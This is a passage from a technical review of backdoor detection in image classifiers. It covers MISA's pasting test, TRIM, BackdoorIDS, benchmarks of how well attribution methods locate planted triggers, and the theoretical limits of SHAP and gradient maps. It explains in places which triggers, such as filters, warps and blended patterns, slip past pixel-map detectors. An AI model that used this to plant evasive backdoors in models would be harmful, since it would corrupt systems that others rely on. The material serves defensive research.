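| Full MISA | 23 for traffic signs | 97.8% | 12.7% |

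The SVM flags the maps of about 70% of clean images as "abnormal" by design. Its parameter $\nu$ caps the share of clean training maps that can fall outside the boundary, and the researchers set it to 0.7. With a lower value, MISA missed more of the complicated triggers. Since most clean images are flagged, it would be a mistake to report the SVM's result on its own.

The pasting test contributes more to detection than the SVM. On the traffic-sign networks, it caught slightly more triggered images without the SVM than with it, but false alarms rose by half. In a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, which used only pixel maps, the SVM flagged every image, so only the pasting test distinguished clean images from triggered ones. It cleared all the clean images and confirmed 96.9% of the triggered ones.

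The map still matters because it determines which pixels to paste. When Kiourti and colleagues replaced DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM and removed the SVM, detection fell from 100% to 70.7% on a traffic-sign network with a square trigger. Removing the SVM should raise detection if anything, so the loss must come from the coarser map. However, this comparison covers only one network and one trigger.

### Triggers that pixel maps miss

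The results above come from maps of inner layers as well as pixels. With pixel maps alone, MISA missed many triggers, including almost all of some types. The second column below shows the attribution each trigger pixel would get if the trigger raised the target logit by 9 in a 32-by-32 image and all its pixels contributed equally.

| Trigger | Share per pixel | Caught from pixels | Caught from inner layers |
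|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch | 1 | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 5-by-5 patch | 0.36 | 85.1% | 96.9% |
| 8-by-8 patch | 0.14 | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre | Depends on size | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| 9 to 16 scattered pixels | 0.56 to 1 | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Random noise over the image | 0.009 | 85.4% | 89.3% |
| Instagram filter | 0.009 | 0.34% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the image | 0.009 | 0% | 98.8% |

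An Instagram filter shifts the colours of the whole photograph, and a smooth trigger adds a pattern that changes gradually from one pixel to the next. If such a trigger adds 0.009 to every pixel's attribution, it raises the mean by 0.009 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The threshold also rises by 0.009, so the mask selects the same pixels as it would without the trigger.

Even a perfect map would not help much with a filter, because the pasting test copies individual pixels and not the filter's effect on the whole image. Pasting a few sepia pixels from a dog's ear into a picture of a truck does not turn the whole picture sepia. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes two other attacks with the same problem. WaNet slightly warps the image, so the trigger lies in how the pixels have moved. SSBA adds a faint pattern computed separately for each image, and a pattern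 made for one image may not work in another. For a suspected filter or warp, the equivalent test is to apply the same transformation to 100 clean images and count how many the model assigns to the target class.

The noise trigger covers the whole image and the mask holds at most a fifth of the values, yet pixel maps caught this trigger 85.4% of the time. Part of the noise must therefore have been enough to activate the backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues had also poisoned 20% of the training images for this trigger, compared with 1% or 10% for the other static ones, and found that more poisoning sometimes raised a trigger's attributions.

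*BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes the same redundancy in triggers that an attacker blends into a large part of an image, where losing part of the trigger hardly changes the network's internal representation. The pasting test can therefore succeed with only a fragment of the trigger, but the replacement test can fail because the network still predicts the target class from what remains.

The patch's position matters as well as its size. A patch in the centre covers the object, so the network's evidence for both classes comes from the same area. For the greyscale images, Kiourti and colleagues say the black baseline causes most of the effect of position.

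Attributions computed at inner layers detect backdoors triggered by filters and smooth patterns because a network can gather faint evidence from the whole image into a few strongly active units. Those units get large attributions, and copying their values into the network while it processes a clean image makes it predict the target class. Because these attributions are for internal units instead of pixels, an investigator can learn from them that the prediction depends on a few internal values, but not that a sepia filter caused it.

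False alarms are also more common from inner layers than from pixels. On networks without a backdoor, MISA flagged 14.7% of images from inner layers and 2.8% from pixels. This is probably because deep layers represent the object's class as well as the trigger, so copying their strongest values often transfers the label of an ordinary image. An alarm therefore does not establish that the network has a backdoor.

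Finally, the detection rate depends heavily on the choice of layer. On 23 traffic-sign networks, layer 12 detected 98.9% of triggered images and layer 20 detected 0.2%. The layers that worked had false-alarm rates of 16% to 39%. The published algorithm checks layers until one flags the image, so its false-alarm rate can't be lower than that of the layer with the highest rate. Yet the full method's false-alarm rate in the ablation, also on 23 traffic-sign networks, was 12.7%. The main results therefore seem to depend on selecting certain layers, which would be difficult for a defender without triggered images.

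### Detectors since MISA

More recent work still uses direct tests, but often without an attribution map. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) introduces TRIM, which divides the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model. TRIM repaints the candidate regions one at a time and marks a region as suspicious if repainting it changes the predicted label. It then repaints all the suspicious regions together and classifies the result. The method needs only the network's predictions.

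Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a changed label alone does not indicate a trigger, since removing part of the object can also change the label. TRIM's main safeguard is skipping any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, on the assumption that it is the main object or the background. On CIFAR-10, with 3-by-3 triggers, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.8%, which suggests that TRIM often repaints parts of real objects.

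Testing one region at a time can miss both triggers when an image contains two for the same class, because removing either one leaves the other in place and the label doesn't change. TRIM still reduced the attack success rate to 3.5% in an experiment with two triggers. Its worst result was 16.3%, on triggers that differ from image to image. Repainting a region takes about 5.9 seconds with a diffusion model and 0.02 seconds with a simple inpainting algorithm.

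BackdoorIDS masks more and more of the image and tracks how the network's internal representation changes. While the trigger still works, the representation stays almost the same, because it depends very little on the rest of the image. Once the masking disables the trigger, the representation depends mainly on the ordinary content instead. This avoids having to guess which region to replace.

*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) notes that defences that locate and inpaint a trigger can depend on the trigger having a definite location. Many current benchmarks contain few such triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) used seven attacks, including blending, warping, low-frequency patterns and image-specific perturbations, and still included STRIP in its comparisons. A pixel map followed by a pasting test would be a poor choice for most of these attacks.

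### How many alarms are real

Detection and false-alarm rates don't say how likely it is that a flagged image contains a trigger. That also depends on how common triggers are. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 has one, and MISA performs at its average for static triggers. Of 100,000 images, 100 are triggered and MISA catches 97. It also flags 15.5% of the 99,900 clean images, or about 15,485. The share of alarms that are real is

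$$\frac{97}{97+15{,}485}\approx0.6\%$$

An investigator would have to look at about 160 flagged images to find one with a trigger.

| Detector | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISA, static average | 97% | 15.5% | 0.6% |
| MISA, pixels only, 3-by-3 patches | 93.6% | 2.9% | 3% |
| STRIP, static average | 58.9% | 1.4% | 4% |
| MISA, digits only | 90.8% | 0.5% | 15% |

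STRIP misses four in ten triggered images, but its alarms are more likely to be correct than MISA's. A detector that catches 97% of triggered images could flag only about 0.1% of clean images if half of its alarms are to be correct.

An alarm from MISA is more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. It multiplies the odds of a trigger by $97/15.5$, or about 6. Suppose an investigator picks out stop signs that the network labelled as speed limits and thinks one in five has a trigger. An alarm would raise the probability for a given image from 20% to 61%, provided MISA flags misclassified clean images no more often than other clean images. The pasting test is therefore much better suited to following up a specific suspicion than to screening every input to a network.

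Comparing alarms can also help separate the real ones from the false ones. If the 97 real alarms come from one fixed patch trigger, they should share a target class and contain nearly the same pasted pixels, while the false ones should contain fragments of many different objects. TRIM records the regions it has already judged suspicious, so that it can recognise a repeated trigger without repainting it.

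## How often attribution maps find a trigger whose place is known

The pasting test can succeed even when the map marks only part of the trigger. Several research groups have set a stricter test, in which they plant a patch at a known place, draw the attribution map for a triggered image and measure how closely the marked pixels match the patch. Most attribution methods do poorly on it. Only one of the benchmarks below included SHAP estimators, and three of the four it tested did no better on average than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

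These scores depend heavily on how the researchers turned a map into a number. The researchers also assumed that a correct map marks the whole patch and nothing else.

### Seven methods on 36 ImageNet networks

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 networks that sort images into ImageNet's thousand classes. The architectures were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, all convolutional. Half of the networks had one target class and a greyscale square as the trigger, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target classes, each with a trigger of its own texture, colour or shape. The trigger was either always in the bottom right corner or placed at random. The researchers took 100 test images, stamped them with the trigger and made maps for those that the network then misclassified.

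Four of the seven methods use gradients: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation (which passes back only positive signals), Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous two together. The other three change the image and record how the output changes. Occlusion slides a window over the image to hide what is underneath. Feature ablation alters one fixed block of pixels at a time. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs for many altered images. SHAP was not among the seven, though LIME is closely related to KernelSHAP.

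To score a map, Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector on it and drew the smallest rectangle around all the edges. They compared this rectangle $B$ with the true trigger area $T$ using intersection over union, or overlap for short:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|B\cap T|}{|B\cup T|}$$

A square of the right size scores 0.6 if it is shifted to one side by a quarter of its width, and 0.33 if it is shifted by half its width.

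The paper's second measure, the recovering rate, is a replacement test with a perfect filling. It replaces everything in the rectangle with pixels from the clean original and counts how often the network then gives the correct label. The table shows averages over all 36 networks, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Average overlap | Average recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 76% |
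| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 64% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 70% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 77% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 89% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that, of the seven methods, only LIME can uncover the whole trigger. LIME had the best recovering rate on 22 of the 36 networks, but its rectangles were often much too large, and its average overlap was the second lowest. For triggers of different shapes in the fixed corner, LIME's recovering rate was 100% on all three architectures, but its overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18. A rectangle that contains the whole trigger and has an overlap of 0.17 has about six times the trigger's area.

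The recovering rate doesn't penalise a rectangle for being too large. One around the entire image would restore the clean photograph and get an almost perfect score. LIME's result is therefore more useful for removing a trigger than for finding out what it looks like.

Some results are also fragile. For shape triggers at random positions, every recovering rate is a multiple of one quarter on VGG-16 and one seventh on ResNet-50, so these rates probably come from about four and seven images, respectively.

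### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Of these benchmarks, only the one by Casper and colleagues includes SHAP. They tested 16 methods from the Captum library on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Four of the 16 estimate SHAP values: GradientSHAP (expected gradients), DeepLiftSHAP (DeepSHAP), KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling (permutation sampling).

Both networks had the same four patch triggers: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch was 64 pixels wide and appeared at a random position in a 224-by-224 image. The researchers varied the patch's colours, added noise and blurred its border so that the network could not just learn to recognise a sharp edge. On the ResNet-50, the triggers worked on 92% to 98% of validation images.

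The score was the Pearson correlation, over all pixels, between the attribution map and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. A correlation of 1 means the map is a flat block of positive colour exactly on the patch. For comparison, the researchers scored the output of a simple edge detector. An edge detector will often mark a picture of a clownfish because the picture has many edges, and it would do so just as well if the network had no backdoor.

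Across 100 images, occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it modestly on average. The other ten methods, including GradientSHAP, DeepLiftSHAP and KernelSHAP, did not. The paper shows the correlations only as a chart, so the gaps are hard to state precisely.

This was a preliminary experiment in a paper mainly about feature synthesis, which constructs likely triggers from scratch. Casper and colleagues used the Captum methods off the shelf. Their account of the experiment doesn't give the baseline, which output was explained, the number of samples or how the perturbation methods grouped pixels, all of which can change a SHAP map.

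The difference in scores between KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling suggests that these settings mattered. The two methods converge on the same values when they are given the same regions, the same baseline and enough samples. The difference must therefore come from sampling error or different settings, and it doesn't show how well Shapley values locate triggers. KernelSHAP may have scored poorly only because it had too few samples.

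Results for occlusion also differ between the two benchmarks. Lin and colleagues tested 60-pixel squares at random positions, a set-up close to that of Casper and colleagues. Occlusion's overlap was 0.10 on VGG-16 and 0.11 on ResNet-50, the lowest of the seven methods on both networks. The studies used different window sizes, triggers and scoring, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. Lin and colleagues used default settings and warn that other settings could change the results for occlusion and feature ablation. A method's rank in one of these benchmarks is a weak guide to its rank in another.

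### How correlation scores a correct map

A map can be correct and still have a low correlation with the patch. Suppose a network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, and a perfect map puts equal positive values on those pixels and zero everywhere else. If the patch covers a share $p$ of the image and the important pixels are a share $s$ of the patch, the correlation is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{s\,(1-p)}{1-sp}}$$

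A 64-by-64-pixel patch in a 224-by-224 image gives $p=0.082$. The perfect map scores 0.48 if a quarter of the patch matters and 0.30 if a tenth does.

Mixed signs have a similar effect. Take a map with all its colour inside the patch, but with red and blue pixels side by side. If $\mu$ is the mean value inside the patch and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, then

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+\sigma^2/\mu^2}}$$

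The value is also 0.30 when the standard deviation is three times the mean, even though the map points to exactly the right place and anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once.

Correct colour outside the patch lowers the correlation less. In a variation on the dog example, suppose the trigger contributes +9 to the frog logit and the dog's head, covering a tenth of the image, contributes −5. If each contribution is spread evenly over its area, the correct map has a correlation of 0.90. If the trigger is class-specific, contributing +5 while the dog's head contributes +3, the correlation is 0.87. The second case is relevant because two of the four patch triggers that Casper and colleagues planted are class-specific. The green star works only on wallets and the strawberry only on red wolves. During training, they also put these triggers on other images without changing the labels,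 so the network had to take the object into account.

The scoring may therefore explain part of the ranking. Occlusion covers a whole window of pixels at a time, so its maps have smooth blocks of colour, while gradient methods give every pixel its own value, often with alternating signs. Of the ten gradient-based methods, only the plain gradient beat the edge detector on average, and Captum's version of it discards the signs by default. This fits the explanation, but nobody has tested it by blurring the SHAP maps, or taking their absolute values, and scoring them again.

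### Scoring small images again

Better evidence that scoring matters comes from Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*. They applied the overlap test of Lin and colleagues to eight ResNet-18 networks, four trained on CIFAR-10 and four on German traffic signs. The triggers were small patches in two patterns, in the bottom right corner or at random positions. They found three faults in the original scoring:

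- It took absolute values for some methods and not for others.
- It selected the salient pixels with a fixed threshold, which can pick out very different areas in different images.
- It scored the rectangle around the selected pixels instead of the pixels themselves. A single stray pixel in the opposite corner can stretch that rectangle over nearly the whole image.

Their corrected version takes absolute values for every method, selects the highest-valued pixels, as many as the trigger has, and measures their overlap with the trigger. The table gives averages over the eight networks.

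| Method | Overlap, original scoring | Overlap, corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Feature ablation | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.05 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, with a white square in the corner as the trigger, LIME's overlap rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Ya and colleagues say the fixed threshold had the largest effect of the three faults. They didn't repeat this on ImageNet, so the correct overlap for the 36 larger networks is unknown.

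Better scoring didn't help the gradient methods, so it widened the gap between them and the methods that run the network on altered images. The gradient methods scored about 0.24, which corresponds to marking only three or four of a trigger's nine pixels. That is still far above chance, which is 0.004 for nine pixels in a 32-by-32 image.

The guided backpropagation results call for caution. Under the corrected scoring, the method's overlap equals the plain gradient's to three decimal places on all eight networks, although the two methods should give different maps. The most likely cause is that the software didn't apply guided backpropagation's special rule for ReLU units, which can happen when a model's code calls ReLU as a function rather than as a separate layer.

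Grad-CAM scored near zero, but its heatmaps are coarse, so choosing exactly nine pixels from the peak is a severe test. Februus succeeded with the same kind of heatmap, but it could remove a much larger area.

### Is the outline of the patch the right answer?

Ya and colleagues' deeper objection is that a backdoored network often responds to patterns other than the one the attacker planted. They ran Neural Cleanse 1,000 times from random starting patterns on four of their networks, all with a white square as the trigger. This method searches for a small pattern that makes a network assign clean images to the target class. Many of the patterns it found were far from the original trigger and activated the target class more strongly.

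A later comparison counted a pattern as working if its loss was less than 1.5 times the real trigger's. On CIFAR-10, only 42% of the working patterns had an overlap of more than 0.3 with the planted square. Two other search methods gave 19% and 10%. On traffic signs, where the required overlap was 0.18, the figures were 83% to 90%.

Ya and colleagues then stamped some of these found patterns on images and scored the maps against them. LIME's overlap fell to between 0.07 and 0.34. On traffic signs, its average rank dropped from 1.25 to 3, behind feature ablation and occlusion. They argue that the benchmark's results are unreliable if the same method looks excellent with one working trigger and mediocre with another.

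This evidence shows less than it may seem to. A pattern that would activate the backdoor from the top left corner isn't present in an image with a white square at the bottom right, so it can't have affected that image's label. The image's SHAP values depend only on combinations of its own pixels with the baseline. Some of the patterns found may also be ordinary adversarial patterns, which a search can find in networks without a backdoor.

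How well a map recovers the trigger's outline depends on how the network uses the trigger's parts. Suppose a network learned only three of the square's nine pixels. A perfect map gives each of those three a third of the credit and the other six none. Its top nine pixels, which are used for scoring, are those three plus six arbitrary pixels with a value of zero. If those six lie outside the square, the overlap is $3/15=0.2$. The perfect map would therefore score slightly below the plain gradient on the benchmark.

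The outline of a trigger can still be right when part of the trigger is enough to produce the target class. If *any* three of a trigger's nine pixels are enough, all nine are interchangeable, so by symmetry each has a Shapley value of one ninth of the total and the outline is exactly right. Lin and colleagues show an AlexNet example in which the detected area covered almost the entire trigger, yet the remaining sliver still produced the target class. The example doesn't show whether the covered pixels mattered too.

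For a nine-pixel trigger, an experimenter can directly measure how credit divides among the pixels. With the clean photograph as the baseline, only the trigger's pixels can have an effect, so there are $2^9=512$ coalitions and the exact Shapley values take 512 runs of the network. Those values would be a better reference than the trigger's outline for dividing credit within the patch. For a larger patch, the experimenter would need to group the pixels into about a dozen cells. In both cases, the values would not measure the effect of the rest of the picture.

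Ya and colleagues changed the networks instead. At each step of training, their method searches for the most effective pattern that differs from the planted trigger, and trains the network to label images with that pattern correctly. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of working patterns that overlap with the real trigger from 42% to 100%, as measured with Neural Cleanse. It also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 91.7% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% on traffic signs.

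On these stricter networks, LIME ranked first, occlusion second and feature ablation third for both datasets. They had the same order by average rank on the ordinary backdoored networks under the corrected scoring. In this case, fixing the scoring changed the ranking far more than fixing the trigger did.

A 64-pixel patch at a random position will sometimes hide the object, and the network may then stop predicting the original label for that reason alone. Red on the patch in the target-minus-original map can therefore partly reflect the hidden object. Comparing the map with the patch's outline does not control for this, as SentiNet does with a noise-filled region.

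Yang and colleagues accept part of the criticism and raise a similar doubt about the test by Lin and colleagues. They keep the planted trigger but hold benchmarks to explicit fidelity criteria. The main reason to keep the trigger is that the alternatives are weak. Deleting pixels produces images that are unfamiliar to the network, and retraining the network on those images means testing a different network. A backdoored network has seen both clean and triggered images in training, so comparing the two kinds of image avoids both problems.

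Yang and colleagues also test the set-up of their benchmark, BackX. They name two choices that can distort a comparison between methods. One is how the researcher processes the map afterwards, which includes the inconsistent use of absolute values that Ya and colleagues found. The other is which output the map explains, for example logits or probabilities. BackX ranks nine methods, but not SHAP, DeepLIFT, LIME or occlusion. The paper mentions expected gradients but doesn't rank them, so BackX can't confirm or overturn the poor result for GradientSHAP.

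### Triggers without an outline

Ya and colleagues restrict their benchmark to patch triggers because nearly all other triggers cover the whole image, and a map that marked everything would be correct but useless for those. They also exclude attacks that poison only images already belonging to the target class, since the network may then rely on the object as well as the trigger.

Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks in Medical Image Classification*, tested maps on three of these less tidy triggers. One changed every black background pixel of a brain scan from 0 to 1, a difference too small to see. Another shifted the scan's pixels according to a fixed noise pattern. The third was a pen mark like those doctors draw on skin next to a mole. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attacks succeeded 100%, 96% and 96%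 of the time.

They used three gradient methods: the plain gradient, guided Grad-CAM, and input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In their example, the network classified a tumour-free scan with the altered background as having a tumour, with 100% confidence. The plain gradient marked the background, while the other two methods marked parts of the brain.

Input × gradient may show the trigger only faintly because it multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Background pixels have a value of 1 and brain pixels have much larger values, so the background looks faint unless its gradients are large enough to compensate. The method's attributions also don't have to add up to the change in the model's output, so the trigger's effect may not appear anywhere on the map. Exact SHAP values against a black baseline would have to include that effect, but they would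 divide it among thousands of background pixels.

The plain gradient also highlighted the background of a clean scan that contained a tumour. Nikulins and colleagues interpreted this as the network checking for the trigger. Without the same map from a clean network, it's hard to rule out that any network trained on such scans would produce the same highlighting.

The researchers inserted and deleted pixels in order of importance, rather than measuring overlap, and tracked the output for 25 images per trigger. The curves were noisy for the shifted scans, perhaps because the trigger and the brain occupy the same pixels. For the pen marks, the researchers conclude that all three methods found the trigger. The example maps support this, but the deletion curves are weak evidence. Deleted pixels became white, and the network labelled an all-white image "malignant", the target class, with 100% confidence.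 Deleting every pixel therefore produced the label that deletion was supposed to remove. The researchers chose white because it gave the best results, so the curves may look better than they would have with an independently chosen colour.

### Why detectors on small images look better

MISA caught 93.6% of images with 3-by-3 triggers using DeepSHAP maps of the pixels alone, which seems to contradict the findings above. In the benchmark by Casper and colleagues, DeepSHAP did no better than an edge detector. Backdoor strength is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups used triggers that worked on about 90% of images or more.

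To pass MISA's pasting test, a map needs to include only enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor. Extra background pixels do little harm unless they stop the trigger from working. Overlap and correlation, by contrast, count every missing pixel. Ya and colleagues showed that changing only the scoring can turn a near-total failure into a near-perfect result, though only for methods that alter the image. No study here scored the same SHAP maps both by outline and by pasting, so the size of this effect for DeepSHAP is a guess.

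Direct comparisons exist for the patch's position and size. The averages come from Lin and colleagues' 18 networks with one target class.

| Method | Overlap, fixed corner | Overlap, random position | Recovering rate, 20-pixel square | Recovering rate, 60-pixel square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.42 | 0.51 | 75% | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 80% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.28 | 67% | 47% |
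| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.54 | 76% | 70% |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 0.29 | 82% | 48% |
| Feature ablation | 0.46 | 0.34 | 80% | 61% |
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.39 | 94% | 67% |

The three methods that alter the image did worse when the trigger was placed at random. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed windows and blocks used in occlusion and feature ablation, which line up with a patch in the corner but cut across one placed at random. Most of the gradient methods did better with random positions, so position probably does not explain the weak results of GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP, unless these two behave differently from the other gradient methods.

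Larger triggers lowered the recovering rate for nearly every method. The plain gradient's average barely changed, but the results differed sharply by network. With the trigger in the fixed corner, its recovering rate fell from 73% to 24% on VGG-16 and rose from 56% to 97% on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, the map marked only the edges of a large square, so replacing the marked pixels left much of the trigger in place. The patches that Casper and colleagues used were slightly larger still, covering 8.2% of the image, compared with 0.9% for a 3-by-3 patch on CIFAR-10.

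Larger images may make triggers harder to find, but none of these studies varied image size while keeping everything else the same. If a trigger raises a logit by 9, each pixel gets an average of 1 in a 3-by-3 patch but about 0.002 in a 64-by-64 patch, so the same noise per pixel obscures the larger patch far more. One joining order also takes 50,176 runs for the pixels of a 224-by-224 image, compared with 1,024 on CIFAR-10. But small images don't guarantee success, since the gradient methods' overlap was only 0.24 in Ya and colleagues' experiments.

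The effect of the baseline on these SHAP results is also untested. With a black baseline like MISA's, any pure black pixels in a smiley's eyes and mouth would get zero attribution, and those pixels may be what the network recognises. Running DeepSHAP on the networks of Casper and colleagues with black, white and averaged baselines would show how much of the failure comes from the choice of baseline.

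## What a gradient-based attribution map cannot prove

Someone who points to a red checkerboard on a "frog" map could be making any of three claims:

- Credit: the method gave these pixels a large share of the frog score.
- Effect: changing these pixels would change the output.
- Mechanism: something inside the network detects this pattern and turns it into "frog".

The map supports the claim about credit, unless saturation or sampling error has spoiled the estimate.

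Attribution values guarantee much less about a pixel's effect on the output than the map's colours suggest. An exact Shapley value averages the changes in output when the pixel is added to different mixtures of image and baseline. A non-zero value means that adding the pixel changes the output for at least one mixture, but that mixture may look nothing like the image in question. A value of zero doesn't rule out an effect, because positive and negative changes can cancel. With integrated gradients, a non-zero value means only that the output responds to the pixel somewhere on the path from the baseline to the image.

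Shapley values cannot support a claim about mechanism, because they depend only on the network's outputs. Two networks with the same output for every image have the same exact Shapley values, even if one detects the trigger with a few dedicated neurons and the other uses thousands. DeepSHAP can give such networks different maps, but the difference may only reflect how somebody wrote the code, as with the two ways to compute a minimum.

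### Equal shares, different effects

Suppose a triggered image contains two patches, P and Q, that together raise the frog logit by 8. The table shows three ways they could do so.

| How the patches work | SHAP value of each | Replacing P in this image | Pasting P alone into a clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 4 | 4 | −4 | +4 |
| Either one is enough | 4 | 0 | +8 |
| Both are needed | 4 | −8 | 0 |

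All three networks have the same map, but the first row is the only one where P's value matches the effect of removing P.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives a more extreme case, a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and each averages zero, every coalition of features except the full one has a value of zero. Each feature therefore gets an equal share of the output, even if one feature is 100 and another is 0.1. Kumar et al. conclude that Shapley values suit models that add up separate effects and can be uninformative about other models.

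Two papers from 2023 argue against Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal rule, one that would no longer explain the prediction if any part were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* gives functions in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions with any number of variables.

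The dog in the three-player example is a mild case. The trigger alone fixes the frog logit at 8, so the dog is not part of any minimal rule, yet its SHAP value is −1. That is a fault if the question is about this image, but not if it is about all the composites.

One response is to assign credit to groups of pixels, as *H-Sets* (2026) does by using second derivatives to find sets of pixels that act together. The paper tests its maps by replacing random subsets of features with baseline values and correlating the change in the logits with the attributions. H-Sets scored higher than integrated gradients and four other methods on every dataset and network in the comparison, which did not include SHAP.

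### Maps from networks with random weights

A map is not evidence about a particular network if a different network would produce the same map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input and comparing the map with the original after each step. They randomised their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

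| Method | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients, input × gradient | The signs changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained |

The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after several steps. The map's rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately if the researchers kept the signs of the attributions, but stayed high if they took absolute values.

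The outline survives because these methods multiply by the pixel's value, or by its difference from the baseline. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white, the rest are black, and the baseline is black. If two networks' gradients are unrelated random numbers from a normal distribution, their input × gradient maps have an expected correlation of zero. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to about 0.58, because the black pixels are zero in both maps. Someone looking mainly at the shape would see the same object in both.

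"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) didn't test SHAP, but DeepSHAP and expected gradients, like some of the methods it did test, multiply by the difference between the input and a baseline. SHAP's red and blue plots at least show whether each attribution is positive or negative.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question how much the test reveals about a method. They point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a sensible map may mark the digit whether or not the network is trained. They designed tasks in which the regions a map should mark differ from those an untrained network would highlight. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, marked only the espresso for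 the trained network and both objects for a random one. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that whether a method passes can depend on the task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems with randomisation checks. A method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Randomising the upper layers may also leave much of the network's behaviour intact, in which case a faithful map should stay partly the same. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, because skip connections let signals bypass the randomised weights. Guided backpropagation also beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients in their occlusion tests, which reversed the ranking from randomisation.

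Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why the maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods change little when the network's weights are randomised. These methods discard negative terms as they work backwards through the network, and the remaining terms add up to something close to the input image, even with random weights. The maps did change when they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them. On this account, such a map shows which parts of the image the network's active neurons carry, and its values do not measure importance.

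The test is still useful for checking one particular map. An analyst can run the same explainer on a copy of the network with random weights and plot both signed maps in one figure. If the checkerboard stays red, its colour is not evidence of anything the network learned. If the red disappears, the map depends on the weights in some way, but this is a weak requirement. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), a paper on a hierarchical Shapley method, reports that all the methods it compared passed when every weight of a small network was randomised.

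### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot, in general, show that more of a feature would raise the score, which is how people often read red in an attribution map.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a network's output rises or falls when pixel $j$ gets slightly brighter. The investigator sees only the attributions and may use any rule to decide. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct answer for networks whose output rises, and the sensitivity the chance for those whose output falls, each for the least favourable network of its kind. For every complete and linear attribution method,

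$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "responds to this pixel" and "ignores it".

"Complete" means additive in the sense used throughout. "Linear" is narrower than Shapley's axiom. It means that if a model adds up a separate function of each pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on that pixel's function. The theorem also requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of networks flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

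Suppose an image has a single pixel, whose brightness $t$ can range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the image has $t=0.6$ and the baseline is black, every complete method gives the pixel the attribution $f(0.6)-f(0)$.

| Network | Attribution | Change if the pixel darkens to 0.5 | Change if it brightens to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10t$ | +6 | −1 | +1 |
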